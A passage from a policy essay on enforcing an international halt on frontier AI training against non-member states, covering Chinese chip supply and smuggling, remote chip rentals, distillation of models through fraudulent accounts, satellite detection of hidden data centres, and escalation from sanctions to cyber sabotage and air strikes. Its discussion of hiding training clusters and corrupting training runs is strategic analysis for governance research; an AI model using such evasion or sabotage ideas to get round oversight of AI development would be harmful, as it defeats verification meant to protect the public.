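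Huawei's supply of AI chips is limited by what SMIC can make. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* predicts that the roughly 750,000 units planned of Huawei's newest chip will fall short of demand. Chinese chipmakers want to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

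A share of 1% or 2% would leave China far behind in a race. The share matters less in a halt, because the members' best models stop improving and China needs only enough chips to surpass them. Even the low estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to more than 62,000 H100s. Running together at 40% of their top speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level GPT-4 was the first to pass, in less than seven weeks. China would have to divert them from paying customers. Scher and colleagues make the same point about unmonitored chips in general: the danger depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's total.

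China also gets foreign chips, some legally. In December 2025 the Trump administration began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, and by May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Many may never arrive, because Beijing has privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Members could end these approvals on the first day of a halt.

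Smuggling is harder to end. Epoch AI's low estimate is that 290,000 chips have been smuggled into China. Trade records suggest that some may have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others over a scheme in which a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion of servers. At least $510 million worth went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). At MIRI's price of about $31,000 for an H100, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips.

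EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China, and used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a government inspection. One of the three men has pleaded guilty and another not guilty. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that another defendant allegedly moved $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, which needed no licence to buy them.

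American enforcement has been slow. Officials investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for more than two years before blacklisting it in November 2026. If American companies were about six months ahead of China when a halt began, an investigation that long would end after China had caught up.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which until recently was legal. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP estimates rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to the computing power China has. Rented chips would then be more than three-eighths of the total.

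For years, the US government let Chinese companies rent advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that this may have been deliberate, since American officials could see what the companies were doing and could cut off their access later. In November, the government cut off much of that access with a new rule. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already in place if a data centre later starts renting them to such customers.

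The rule doesn't cover sales to companies inside the United States, even those with a Chinese parent, because such sales are not exports. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States leased or sold their chips on to Southeast Asia. The threshold also suits a race better than a strict halt. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than six weeks for 10^24 FLOP, the most MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

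Rented chips are still the easiest to cut off, because the data centre's owner can close an account in a day and could lose its business by refusing. Members of an allied halt could quickly end China's chip rentals and legal purchases, and could reduce smuggling, but China would keep its own production and every chip already in the country.

### If China joins

If China joined the halt, inspectors could watch Huawei and SMIC, and the largest buyer of smuggled chips would leave the market. Koopmanschap and Barten think members could then track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Frontier chip factories are too large and complex to build secretly, and if tracking failed, members could stop production altogether.

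This assumes that members control the factories. If a halt bound only the United States and China, TSMC, ASML and two of the three memory makers would be in countries outside it. The United States has some power over them. The November rule requires factories anywhere to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer. Designers based in Israel can't be authorised and face immediate disruption unless they are already approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington can already interfere, then, when a company in one friendly country asks a factory in another to make its chips, but this would be much harder if Taiwan's government objected.

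China would also have to control its exports. Anthropic describes a future in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres built on older Chinese chips spread through poorer countries. Those chips could run existing models adequately, but an outsider with enough of them could also train new models.

Some outsiders would have large stocks of chips before any halt began. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates reached a deal with the United States to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). If each chip were only as fast as an H100, one year's imports could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days. Members would want to know who runs the data centres, because an American operator would have to obey an American order to stop training and a local one might not.

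### How few chips are enough?

A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, does 4 × 10^14 useful ones if developers keep it 40% busy. Sixteen such chips together do 6.4 × 10^15 a second. To reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP they would need

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Ten thousand chips do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, about 290 days, for a run a hundred times larger. The table extends the calculation to other sizes and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what each site looks like from outside.

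| H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Large cooling plant on a small building; draws 10 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Very hard to hide |

Better algorithms shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and Egan gives a similar rate, a halving every eight months. At the threefold rate, 10,000 chips could match the original 10^26 run in about 96 days after one year and 32 days after two. The 16 chips that MIRI would let anyone keep unmonitored could match a 10^24 run in 20 months after one year and in under seven months after two. MIRI's other estimate, a fall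 of 16 to 60 times a year, would cut the 10,000-chip run to between five and 18 days after one year.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point, measured by the amount of compute that is enough to break an agreement. As that amount falls, more people can gather enough chips and each site becomes harder to find. Inspectors can watch monitored chips and track new ones from the factory whether the cluster is large or small. Finding undeclared chips fails first, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

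This breaking point rests on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may be impossible to trace, which would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips.

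Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, at least until algorithms improved. They would do little to enforce a limit of 10^24, since a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it in a month. Even if an outsider ran its data centres openly, members would have to find the smuggled chips in transit.

After members cut off an outsider's chip supply, its existing chips would gradually wear out, but its research would make each remaining chip more useful. Suppose that 10% of the chips fail each year (an invented figure) and that efficiency triples annually. The outsider's training capacity would then grow by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a year. It would shrink only if more than two-thirds of the chips failed each year.

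But the threefold rate comes from a worldwide research effort, and a halt would stop most of it. If the outsider's own researchers improved their methods by only 11% a year, wear on its chips would cancel the gain. So members who want an outsider's old chips to lose their value also have to keep new methods from it.

### Can members keep their methods to themselves?

Members of a strict halt would stop looking for better ways to train general models, so over time they would have fewer new secrets to protect. MIRI's draft would ban such research by law, along with research that makes the halt harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people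 have the necessary skills. They also cite American limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent.

A single leaked idea could help outsiders a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, can be described in one paper, yet it cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. DeepSeek released its R1 model four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. According to Egan, observers suspected distillation but also informal talk at Silicon Valley parties.

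Limits on researchers would be difficult to enforce. A member could forbid its researchers to do frontier work abroad and prosecute any who came home after doing it, but this would not deter someone who meant to stay away. It might persuade some to leave before the law took effect. Chinese researchers in the United States, for example, could go home. Members could more easily control publication, since most frontier researchers work for a few companies that already keep many of their methods secret.

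Secrecy also has drawbacks. Safety researchers need to know how models work, and a method that makes training cheaper may be equally useful for a medical model. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Publishing all AI research, as Plan A proposes, would avoid these drawbacks and is safe enough if members control nearly all the chips. Publishing would be much more dangerous if China stayed outside the agreement, with Huawei's factories running and a large stock of foreign chips.

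Model weights need better protection than methods, because whoever copies them gets a finished model. The US government removed its export control on the weights of the most advanced models in the same November rule that restricted rented chips, according to Holland & Knight. It had never enforced that control, and a licensing rule wouldn't stop a thief anyway. Members would have to rely on the security of their companies' data centres, which the AI Futures Project considers far too weak against a determined state. A halt would give engineers time to improve it, but companies would still be serving their models from data centres around the world, so thieves would have many copies to target. Nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

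### Do defences against distillation work?

Because existing models stay in use during a halt, outsiders could keep collecting their answers and training on them. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Developers can look for such accounts and close them. They can also hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training.

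Both methods seem to help. Anthropic reports that its defences have cut the amount of harvested data by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that recovery of its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%.

These are the companies' own figures, and they cover only the harvesting the companies noticed. Someone whom Anthropic blocks can also try another developer. Even the harvesting that gets past a developer's defences may be enough to improve a model. Anthropic counted 180 million messages to five Chinese companies in five months, or 36 million a month. If its defences stopped 99% of them, 360,000 a month would still get through. At that rate, it would take a little over two months to collect the 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed to triple a small model's mathematics score. If the defences stopped 90%, it would take about a week.

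The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek chose its examples carefully and took them from its own model, whose reasoning it could read in full. That suggests hiding the reasoning may protect a model better than reducing the number of messages. A halt would make both defences less effective. Today, a company that collects a model's answers slowly ends up copying an outdated model. If a halt kept the model from changing, collecting slowly would only delay the copy.

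Governments could support these defences. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks, and Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such attacks are illegal. Anthropic also argues that cutting off chips would make distillation less useful, because a company needs a minimum amount of compute to train on what it has taken.

### Would chips or know-how be better to withhold?

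Gan used the catch-up model to compare cuts in the follower's own research with cuts in diffusion. In the simple version of the model, a small percentage cut in research adds time in proportion to the raw lead, while the same cut in diffusion adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the raw lead. If the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, both quantities are six months, so a 10% cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

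The fuller model gives these results:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | – |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 2.9 |

Halving diffusion adds roughly twice as much time as either halving the growth of the follower's research capacity or slowing its research by 25%. But halving growth leaves the follower with all the chips it has at the start, and growth matters little in a contest that lasts only a year. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, members would have to take away about 44% of the follower's research compute to slow its research by 25%. Cutting off only China's rented chips would slow Chinese research by about 13%, if those chips really are a quarter of its total. By the simple formula, that would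 add less than a month.

The ranking also depends on how much the follower copies. In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. In the case that looks more like China, diffusion supplies 61% and catching up takes 9.1 months. Under the simple formula, cutting that follower's own research is almost twice as effective as cutting diffusion by the same percentage. Gan doesn't consider what each policy would cost or whether it is possible. Members know how to refuse a chip order, but nobody has shown how to halve the flow of ideas between two countries.

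If China stayed outside the agreement, denying it chips and know-how would gain members a few months. That might let them halt for slightly longer, but they could not halt for several years without China passing them. Denial would do much more against countries that have few chips and no chip industry.

### Would allies continue refusing to sell?

Western governments tried something similar during the Cold War. From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The arrangement was informal, with no treaty, and lasted until 1994.

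CoCom seems to have had some effect. In 1978 the official in charge of the Pentagon's export controls estimated that limits on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of the controls written with China in mind, argues that the controls were probably not the main reason for the lead, because the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it did obtain.

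The best-known breach of Cold War export controls came to light in 1987, when American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the milling machines used to make the propellers. Both countries were American allies, but each company had more to gain from the sale than its government had from stopping it.

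The list of banned goods also grew. Officials began with military products, then decided that design and manufacturing skills mattered more, and by the late 1970s the Pentagon had a list of 15 broad areas of technology. One influential report recommended controlling ordinary commercial computers because using them would prepare Soviet society for more advanced ones. Allies lost more trade with each addition and became less willing to enforce the rules. When Washington tried to impose its controls directly on allied companies, it caused political crises in its alliances.

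Members would have a stronger reason to expand controls during a halt, because as algorithms improved they would have to stop smaller shipments and then weaker chips. Scher and colleagues warn that at the present rate of progress even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A Dutch or South Korean company might accept losing its Chinese data-centre customers, but it would be much less willing to give up sales of ordinary electronics.

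*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that such controls are more difficult today than during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was a common enemy that bought little, whereas China is a major customer of the countries that would have to refuse it. China is also much better at using foreign technology. But CoCom had to police everything from software to machine tools, while members of a halt could concentrate on a few products that each have one to three suppliers. An allied halt would also be fairer than CoCom in one respect, because American companies would themselves give up frontier AI. And if China joined, the customer that allies most want to keep would be inside the agreement.

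### Does denial speed up self-sufficiency?

The usual objection to export controls is that they give a country a reason to build its own industry. Esposito and Sergi think each change in American policy makes the United States look less reliable as a supplier and pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips. There is good evidence that they are moving that way. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026 and did not give Nvidia similar access. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply almost all of that market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware.

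Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that there is little evidence the programmes will challenge American leadership. Beijing's response to the H200 supports the first point. When Washington offered China this good chip, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, and a vice-premier reportedly called those who refused domestic chips traitors. Controls may have contributed to that attitude, but it persisted after they were lifted. Members of a halt would therefore gain little by selling chips to China in the hope of keeping it dependent.

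Most other outsiders have not yet tried to build a chip industry, but a sudden embargo could persuade India or the Gulf states to start, perhaps with Chinese help if China were also outside the agreement. Egan warns that heavy restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. Some close American allies already want computing power that doesn't depend on the United States.

Analysts whom UDN cites think China will need at least ten years, and possibly 50, to match today's EUV machines. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is more optimistic. He thinks Chinese chips are only two years behind in quality and expects the shortage of factory capacity to ease in about five years. That would be soon enough to matter in the halt MIRI proposes, which could last for decades. In a halt of two or three years, China's existing chips would matter much more than any factory it had yet to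 build.

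## What could members do about an outsider that went ahead anyway?

If an outsider had enough chips and kept training stronger models, members would have to persuade it to stop, force it to, or accept the result. MIRI's draft treaty sets out steps that begin with diplomacy and end with military strikes. At every step members would need to know what the outsider was doing, but it would have no duty to let inspectors in.

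### Could members find the project?

A government that never joined the halt might build its data centres openly, because it has broken no promise. It would start hiding them if it feared sabotage or air strikes, so threats of force would make them harder for members to find.

A large project in the open is easy to find. Commercial satellite images show data halls, substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling-tower fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official announcements and found inconsistencies, so the images are a useful check on what a government or company says. They can't show the number or type of chips in a hall.

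Members would need to notice such a site before the chips were running. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, which leaves little time to organise sanctions, let alone a strike. Construction usually takes much longer, though xAI needed only about four months to install its first 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis.

Factories are also good places to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would normally reveal the site, since only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have them, but they would attract less attention at an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter, but an outsider could refuse to admit them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that members could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000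 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

A state could also build a data centre underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else. It adds that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 150 megawatts, so one such reactor might power them without any visible transmission lines. The work chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, 10 megawatts of chips three years newer than the H100 would do the work of about 41,000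 H100s, at a site barely large enough for satellites to find.

The sea floor is a worse hiding place. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which they could hardly do inside a sealed steel capsule. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and members could track them. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised factory.

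Members could use sales records to estimate how many chips there were to find. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government programme would have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that data centres need many other specialised parts, whose suppliers could also provide information. But sales records don't show where the chips are now, and members would not see Huawei's records at all if China stayed outside the agreement.

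The people on a large project are harder to hide than its chips, because any of the researchers, cooling engineers and suppliers it needs might talk. MIRI's draft offers asylum to informants and their families. But their information can come late. The defector who revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme reached Britain more than 15 years after it began.

Iran shows how well a determined state can resist all these methods. After UN inspectors lost access to its bombed nuclear sites in 2025, they turned to commercial satellite images. They saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched uranium. But they could not confirm the purpose of activity at the bombed sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU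 instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026) reported in November that inspectors still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had announced in June 2025. By then the US State Department was offering $20 million for information.

A handful of researchers looking for a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be even harder to detect. Splitting a large training run among many small buildings would help an outsider less, at least for now, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes requiring slow connections between groups of chips under the halt, which would make training inefficient but leave existing models usable. An outsider that scattered its chips would face the same inefficiency until it found better methods.

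Members could also act against an AI project that did not exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had.

### From diplomacy to air strikes

Under MIRI's draft, any member with credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may take "protective actions" against it, whether or not that state has joined the agreement. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

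Diplomacy requires little from members except time. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to join. It concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Such a government could also negotiate for months while its engineers kept working.

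Sanctions reduce members' own trade, and their record against nuclear programmes is mixed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these did not make North Korea stop. Under sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb, and most UN sanctions ended. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

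Iran was getting something in return for limiting its nuclear program and wanted to sell its oil, whereas North Korea traded little and its leaders saw the bomb as their protection. A rich country with an AI industry would have more trade to lose than either, but also more ways to retaliate. In a US-China halt, for example, Taiwan or the Netherlands could respond to sanctions by withholding chips or chipmaking machines that members need to run their existing AI.

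Cyber sabotage is the first step that would directly damage the project. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. Against an AI project, attackers might corrupt the training data or make a run fail repeatedly. Large runs often fail without sabotage, so engineers might take some time to suspect an attack, but they are also used to restarting. Once the outsider noticed, it could disconnect the cluster from outside networks and attack members' data centres in return. Its newer model could also help it find and fix the flaws that members were exploiting, so cyber sabotage would probably work best early in a halt.

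Members could seize chips at sea or in a friendly port, but taking them from a data centre inside the outsider's territory would require soldiers. They could switch chips off remotely only if the chips had a secure mechanism for doing so, which current chips lack. Physical sabotage might be easier, since damaging the cooling equipment, transformers or generators can shut down a large cluster. Sabotage can also be hard to trace. Denmark, Germany and Sweden confirmed that the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines were deliberate, but it proved difficult to establish who was responsible. An outsider could guard its equipment, keep spares, and sabotage the members' power supplies in turn.

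The last resort is to destroy the outsider's data centres. The draft would require an attacking member to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The member could not use the threat from AI as an excuse to annex territory or replace a government. Data centres are vulnerable to fairly cheap weapons. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attacks cut off power and triggered fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Burying or defending such sites is expensive and might not protect them from a long campaign by swarms of drones.

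Members have the same vulnerability. They would still be running existing models during a halt, so an outsider with drones or missiles would have many targets.

### What did the strikes on Iran achieve?

In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The advocates' website cites the American strike under the heading "This method has worked before."

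The later record is less encouraging. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, but Iran then shut them out of the bombed sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025) reports that European powers reimposed UN sanctions in response, but Iran did not let the inspectors back in. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva ended without a deal, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says that this war also hit nuclear facilities, and that in September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

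In November 2026 the inspectors still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With further enrichment, that could be enough for about ten bombs. Iran is not known to have built one, and the strikes damaged equipment that it would have to repair or replace. But the strikes also left the attackers knowing much less about the programme, and a little over eight months later they were at war again over the same problem.

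Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. A government considering whether to join a halt could likewise conclude that if it let inspectors in, their reports might be used to choose targets.

Bombing an AI project might delay it longer than bombing a nuclear project would. A country can hide a small quantity of uranium in a tunnel for years, but chips are useful only with a lot of power and cooling, so members might detect any surviving chips when the outsider switched them on. If members controlled the chip supply, the outsider could not replace the ones it lost. A finished model would be easier to hide, as uranium is, because its weights fit on a few hard drives and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Members would therefore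 have to strike before training ended, when the evidence that the project was dangerous would be weaker.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that governments would sabotage a dangerous AI project even without a treaty. In their view, a great power that saw a rival turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance would interfere with the rival's training runs or, if that failed, attack its data centres. Since each country would expect this, they think none would try to gain such dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no country will start a nuclear war it cannot survive.

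To keep this stable, the paper recommends that rivals explain in advance how they would escalate, let each other observe their data centres, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage with or without such measures, and that the measures could turn those threats into a working system of deterrence.

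MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the theory has no clear red line that rivals can monitor. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually, and nobody can say which improvement would justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a great deal also depends on what rivals can see of each other's chips and data centres. They could miss a project that was in a hidden site or that advanced through better algorithms without adding chips, or they could mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance. Hardened sites are another problem, since a country that could survive the sabotage has less reason to fear it.

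A fast takeoff would make all of this worse. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, AI covers the second half of the capability scale in three months. In that time a government would have to notice the change, convince itself that the evidence was sound, and decide to attack. It could be too late if it waited for certainty, but it might start a war over a false alarm if it acted early. Even if the attack was limited, a country that lost its data centres and part of its power grid could think an invasion or a nuclear strike was coming.

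Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments would consider sabotage, but that doesn't show the threat would make a rival stop. Stuxnet and years of open Israeli threats did not end Iran's enrichment programme. Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Enforcing a treaty would be clearer than MAIM in some respects. Under MAIM, both countries can keep developing AI until one seems about to win. Members of a halt would have stopped already, so they would be asking the outsider only to do the same. They would also have a numerical limit, 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, and a shared body to collect evidence. Threats of sabotage might keep AI capabilities low without a treaty, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such an arrangement may be the default.

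In an essay comparing its treaty to wartime alliances, MIRI thinks some governments will be too attracted by the prize for any threat to deter them, so members must be ready to make it impossible for those governments to build superintelligence.

But the two approaches would look similar to an outsider. The draft lets a single member decide that the evidence is good enough and attack. The treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards. The council decides by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

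### Which outsiders could members threaten?

A small state that imports its chips would be the easiest to stop. If an American company ran the data centre, the US government could order it to end the training run. If not, members could stop deliveries of spare parts and threaten sanctions that a small economy could not bear for long. They might never need to use force. But a country without nuclear weapons can still do real damage, as the Iranian drone attacks show. A small state with a powerful protector would also be much harder to coerce.

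Nuclear weapons largely rule out air strikes against an outsider, but members could still restrict its trade. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite 20 years of sanctions, partly because it had so little trade to lose. It also has few chips, so members could probably contain its AI programme by stopping it from getting more. In a US-China halt, the more capable nuclear-armed outsiders would include Britain, France and Israel. They trade heavily with members and depend on American technology, so economic pressure would be more likely to work on them than it was on North Korea.

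The threat is weakest against a great power. If the United States and its allies halted and China did not, an attack on Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Broad sanctions would hurt members almost as much as China, and China could respond by restricting the minerals and manufactured goods that members' industries need. Members might try some covert cyber sabotage, but China could do the same to them. Their only realistic choices would be to reach an agreement with China or resume development themselves.

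### Would force be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to restore international peace, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter. It argues that superintelligence would threaten every state, and so quickly that states might have to start defending themselves before the threat was complete. Many lawyers accept that a state can act first against an imminent attack. Training a model is much further from an armed attack, especially if the danger is that the developer will accidentally lose control of the model. Israel also claimed self-defence when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

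Under the draft, members promise not to treat each other's protective actions as aggression. This promise would not bind an outsider, because a treaty creates obligations only for states that have accepted it. The UN Charter also takes precedence over any treaty that conflicts with it. If members bombed an outsider's data centre, the outsider would have suffered an armed attack and would have a much clearer right to self-defence than the members.

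The lower steps raise fewer legal problems. A state can usually decide whom to trade with, subject to any trade agreements it has signed. The legality of cyber sabotage is less certain, and many lawyers consider an operation like Stuxnet, which physically destroyed equipment, a use of force.

Members would have the strongest legal case if the UN Security Council backed them. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including one that never signed the halt, just as its sanctions applied to North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The Council could therefore act against a small state that none of the five would protect, but not against China if it stayed outside a halt by the United States and its allies, or against Britain or France if they stayed outside a US-China halt.

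A government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore the law. But its allies might then refuse to let it use their bases or airspace, and neutral countries would have more reason to side with the outsider.

### Who would bear the cost?

Every member would benefit if an outsider stopped, whoever made it stop. Suppose there are ten members, stopping the outsider is worth 10 to each of them, and the member that carries out a strike loses 30, including from retaliation. Together the members would gain 100 and lose 30. But a member acting alone would lose 30 to gain 10, so each would prefer to wait for another to act. If they shared the loss equally, each would lose 3 and gain 10.

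MIRI's draft does little to solve this problem. It permits members to use force but never requires it, and its article on protective actions has no rule for sharing the costs. Members are "encouraged, but not obligated" even to help look for dangerous projects in outside countries. Under sanctions, each exporter would have a reason to keep selling to its customers and leave enforcement to the others.

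MIRI's essay on alliances argues that countries accept enormous costs when they are frightened enough. The Second World War, for example, took more than 40% of American output at its peak. But in the essay's scenario, only one of the two leading powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal, while the other has doubts, so the more confident one would bear most of the cost.

A member might also act too soon. In June 2025 Israel, which felt most threatened by Iran's nuclear programme, attacked first, and the United States joined the war nine days later. Under MIRI's draft, the most frightened member could start a conflict in the same way, and the outsider might retaliate against members that had thought the evidence too weak to justify an attack.

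## Would smaller powers do better by joining or by staying out?

Most states could not build frontier AI in the next few years even if nobody tried to stop them. Members would still want them to join, because an outsider can hide smuggled chips or host a laboratory that has left a member state. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, and MIRI points out that this burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it. Some middle-sized states matter much more than the rest because they have large data centres, capable researchers or chip factories. Each government would decide by its own interests, which can favour staying out even if it wants the halt to succeed.

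### Why voluntary agreements stay small

Free-riding means benefiting from something that others provide. If a halt prevents a catastrophe, it protects Portugal whether or not Portugal signs. Portugal's signature would add very little to that protection, but Portugal would bear the full burden of complying.

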